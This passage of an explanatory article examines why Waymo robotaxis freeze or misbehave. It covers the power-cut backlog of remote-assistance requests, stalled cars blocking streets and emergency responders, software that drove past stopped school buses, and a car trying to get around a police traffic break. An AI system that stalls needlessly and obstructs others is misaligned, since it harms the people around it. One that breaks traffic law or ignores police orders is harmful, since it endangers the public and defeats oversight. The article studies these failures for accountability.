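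Waymo gave its explanation three days later in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

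This explains why some of the cars got stuck, though the explanation comes from Waymo, which holds the logs. Waymo published the number of signals its cars crossed, but not the number of confirmation requests or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't work out what share got stuck. It also said the outage caused gridlock across the city, which would have trapped some of its cars along with everyone else's. It didn't say whether any car received confirmation but still couldn't cross because human drivers kept going, as one would expect at a busy junction with dead lights.

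### How remote assistance works, and how it runs out

A driverless car that can't choose an action can send a request for remote assistance. At Waymo, according to InsideEVs, a staff member reviews the request and tells the car how to proceed. This helps when the uncertainty lasts, such as when a traffic light may have failed. It is little help in choosing a gap in moving traffic, because the gap will usually be gone before anyone reviews the request.

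The arrangement also relies on cars needing help at different times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten assistants each take 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 30 a minute. On a normal evening, 20 requests arrive each minute, and most cars get a quick answer. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes ten minutes to reach the front. Even if the rate then drops back to 20, the staff need half an hour to clear the queue. If the power stays off, the queue keeps growing until so many cars are stopped and waiting that few others remain to send new requests.

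The order in which staff answer the cars also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis in pictures of the power cut were blocking other robotaxis. If five cars are stopped in a line, answering the fifth car first frees none of them. Smith suggests that staff may need to free particular cars before others, and that this is difficult for a company whose system treats each car as independent.

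Before Waymo published its account, Smith had offered three explanations and labelled them speculation. The power cut might have taken down the wireless networks, leaving the cars unable to receive help. Staff might have reached the cars, but the cars' software might have rejected everything they recommended. Or the company might have handled the queue badly, making delays even longer than the staff shortage would explain. Waymo's backlog fits the third explanation best, though it doesn't rule out the others for individual cars. A car that rejects staff recommendations would be the hardest to free. Adding staff wouldn't help, because the hard constraints that ruled out every move for the planner could also rule out every move a person suggests.

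Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a live lane to wait for help should be classed as level 4, as it usually is. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that ranks automated driving by level, expects a level 4 car to reach a safe state without human help. Smith says a car that stops in traffic where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs at level 3, where the system can depend on a person to take over.

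As the outage went on, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. California has since adopted rules for emergencies, announced in April 2026. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also require a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Sierra Daily News reported that the rules also set new standards for remote-operations staff. But the 30-second limit applies to calls from officials, not to requests from cars, so a queue like the one in December could still form, and a car stuck in it couldn't leave a restricted area on time.

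### Stuck in a dead end, in gridlock and at a green light

In January 2026, two Waymo cars stopped nose to side at a junction on a dead-end street in San Francisco's North Beach. A third stopped behind them, blocking the street. CarScoops reported that the cars stayed there until a Waymo employee came and moved them manually.

It looked like a deadlock and may have been one, but local television reported that the first two cars might have touched lightly while one of them was turning. If so, they may have stopped because of the contact, not because each was waiting for the other. In that case, the third car was at the end of a chain, like the car behind the broken-down van. The chain would have become a circle only if one of the first two cars needed the road under the third to back out. Waymo has the data to tell these possibilities apart, but the reports came with no official explanation.

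The gridlock of 4 July 2026 involved many more cars and began in a more ordinary way. Dozens of Waymos stalled in traffic after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Several ran out of battery, and crews had to tow them. One resident spent two hours in the jam, and people got out of their cars to shout at the empty vehicles. In an unrelated incident that weekend, a Waymo caught fire after driving over a lit firework.

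It is well established that some cars' batteries went flat, but this explains only why those cars could no longer leave. When a car runs out of charge while stuck in a queue, it makes the gridlock worse, because the vehicles behind it can't move until a tow truck gets through. The reports don't show which of the other cars were holding up the queue and which were only waiting in it. A more assertive planner would have helped, at most, the cars that were holding it up.

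The cause of another case is unknown. In a video posted in May 2026, a woman sat behind two Waymos at a traffic light while it turned green ten times, and eventually called the emergency number. She was there for about 50 minutes, according to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*. Unless both cars were turning across oncoming traffic, they had priority at each green light, so endless yielding is an unlikely explanation. A lost data connection, a fault or an unanswered request for help would all look the same to the driver behind.

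Stalled robotaxis cause problems for other people, whatever made them stop. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation in which San Francisco officials complained that police often have to attend to stalled robotaxis. City leaders in Austin told CNN that Waymos had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. Waymo replied that such incidents occur in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

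### More decisive driving

Waymo's documented steps towards more assertive driving in 2025 were narrow. After the power cut, Waymo said it had introduced its confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its service, and was now giving the cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This information reduces the car's uncertainty about what its sensors detect, so it can proceed without requesting confirmation. The change removes one reason for waiting at dark junctions, but doesn't make the car more likely to push into a gap in front of a human driver.

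Another change, made earlier that year, did lead cars to move when they should have waited. Waymo had already given its software features to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety agency, a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The error then unfolded in this order:

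1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The new prediction method led the software to conclude that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The car drove on to get out of the way, while the law still required it to wait.

A change in prediction had inadvertently triggered existing features that made the cars move on around school buses. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the new software by 17 November.

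After the fix, the software ranks staying still for a school bus above keeping out of other vehicles' way. A standard way to prevent freezing is to penalize the car for obstructing others, so engineers have to find in advance every situation in which obstructing others is correct.

Claims Journal reported in *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's update had failed. Most of the violations in question happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

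### The traffic break, the freeway ban and the recalls

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while a crew cleared debris, a procedure called a traffic break. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars usually switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, and the drivers behind understand that they must not pass.

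A driverless Waymo reached the front of the stopped traffic and tried to get around it. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video in which the car edges towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitates. One officer swerved into the opening, and the Waymo returned to its lane. Rivers adds that it had driven briefly onto the shoulder. The Highway Patrol confirmed that its officers had blocked the car. The reports don't mention a citation.

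From outside, this resembles probing. The car made a small move and withdrew when another driver refused to give way, which would have been reasonable at a merge. The mistake was to treat a police order as an obstacle. A more timid car might have stayed in line, but an assertive car would have too if it had recognised the traffic break. Without an account from Waymo of how its software classified the patrol cars, the incident is weak evidence that the company's driving had become too assertive.

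Five days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Its main stated reason was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. The agency told TechCrunch that it acted after three cars had entered a closure on US Route 101, and after the separate traffic break incident with the Highway Patrol, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) attributed the ban to the traffic break alone. The ban remains until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped using freeways elsewhere, so the halt covered all five areas where it had driven on them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its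 self-driving cars*).

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. The recall for closed freeway lanes (26E086) lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them. It had no software fix yet, so it kept the cars off freeways.

Waymo had tried to fix this before. It recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 and on 16 June began installing an update to make them recognise and avoid construction zones, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The autumn incidents suggest that the update didn't work well enough. But the June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system and the November one also covers the sixth, so some of the later incidents may have involved cars that the first recall left out.

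Waymo designed the June update to detect when a car is in a construction zone, which suggests that its cars had been failing to recognise some of these zones. Such a failure is different from assertiveness, because even a very cautious planner will use a closed lane if the car's software has classified it as open.

The other November recall concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo was obeying an officer until something briefly hid the officer from view, Claims Journal reported. Waymo had finished updating its cars by 6 November. An officer's instruction to wait still applies when the officer is out of sight, so the car seems to have failed to remember it. The collision is little evidence of how willing the cars are to push ahead.

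Of these cases, only the school-bus recall documents a car that moved off because its designers didn't want it to obstruct others. The freeway incidents are still relevant to freezing because engineers might respond by making cars stop whenever a lane might be closed. That would reduce incursions but cause more needless stops like those in The Conversation's recordings.

### Crash rates beside those of human drivers

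In its latest published comparison, from September 2026, Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, according to Rivers. Waymo produced this figure itself, and it depends on which human drivers, roads and crashes the company used for comparison. Even so, the difference is too large for moderate errors in the comparison to reverse it.

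The figure doesn't show how much of the difference comes from caution at merges and junctions. A car can also avoid serious crashes by never getting drunk or tired, keeping to the speed limit and braking early, and none of these causes freezing. The more that readiness to wait contributes, the more safety Waymo would lose by making its cars more assertive. Even if the serious-crash rate doubled, it would still be 90 per cent below that of human drivers, so the headline figure could look excellent even after safety had clearly worsened.

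A crash rate also leaves out most of the harm a stopped car can cause, such as a collision between two other cars swerving around it or a delay to a fire engine.

### What companies don't have to report

Under a federal standing order from NHTSA, companies must report crashes involving automated vehicles, with a shorter deadline for the more serious ones. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of one such filing, lists a crash that put someone in hospital as a five-day report. Another copy from Platform Aeronaut lists a collision with only property damage as a monthly report. It gives the Waymo's movement as "stopped" but doesn't show whether the car had a good reason to be stopped at that junction, and there would have been no crash report if nobody had hit the car.

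California's new rules go somewhat further. They call for broader data reporting, according to Sierra Daily News, and let police cite a company when its car breaks a traffic law. But a citation depends on an officer noticing the violation, and companies still don't have to report every needless wait. That requirement would be hard to write, because the car's log wouldn't mark any wait as needless. The data recorder defined in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* stores sensor information from the 30 seconds before a collision, so it isn't designed to capture waits that don't end in a collision.

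Regulators can miss even clear violations when nobody crashes. NHTSA opened its first school-bus inquiry because of a media report about a Waymo in Atlanta, and the agency's summary of the inquiry shows no reports from the manufacturer. According to Maxwell, Arizona lawmakers proposed requiring companies to report near misses, but the bill failed.

Most of what the public knows about standstills therefore comes from bystanders' videos, which overrepresent dramatic incidents. People film three robotaxis blocking a street, but probably not one that waits two minutes at the end of a merging lane before getting in, which is the case most of the research on freezing is about. Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles (about 99 million kilometres) since 2023, according to a California State Assembly paper. Without a count of needless waits over that distance, nobody outside the company can calculate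 how often its cars freeze, or whether they do so less often than in 2023.
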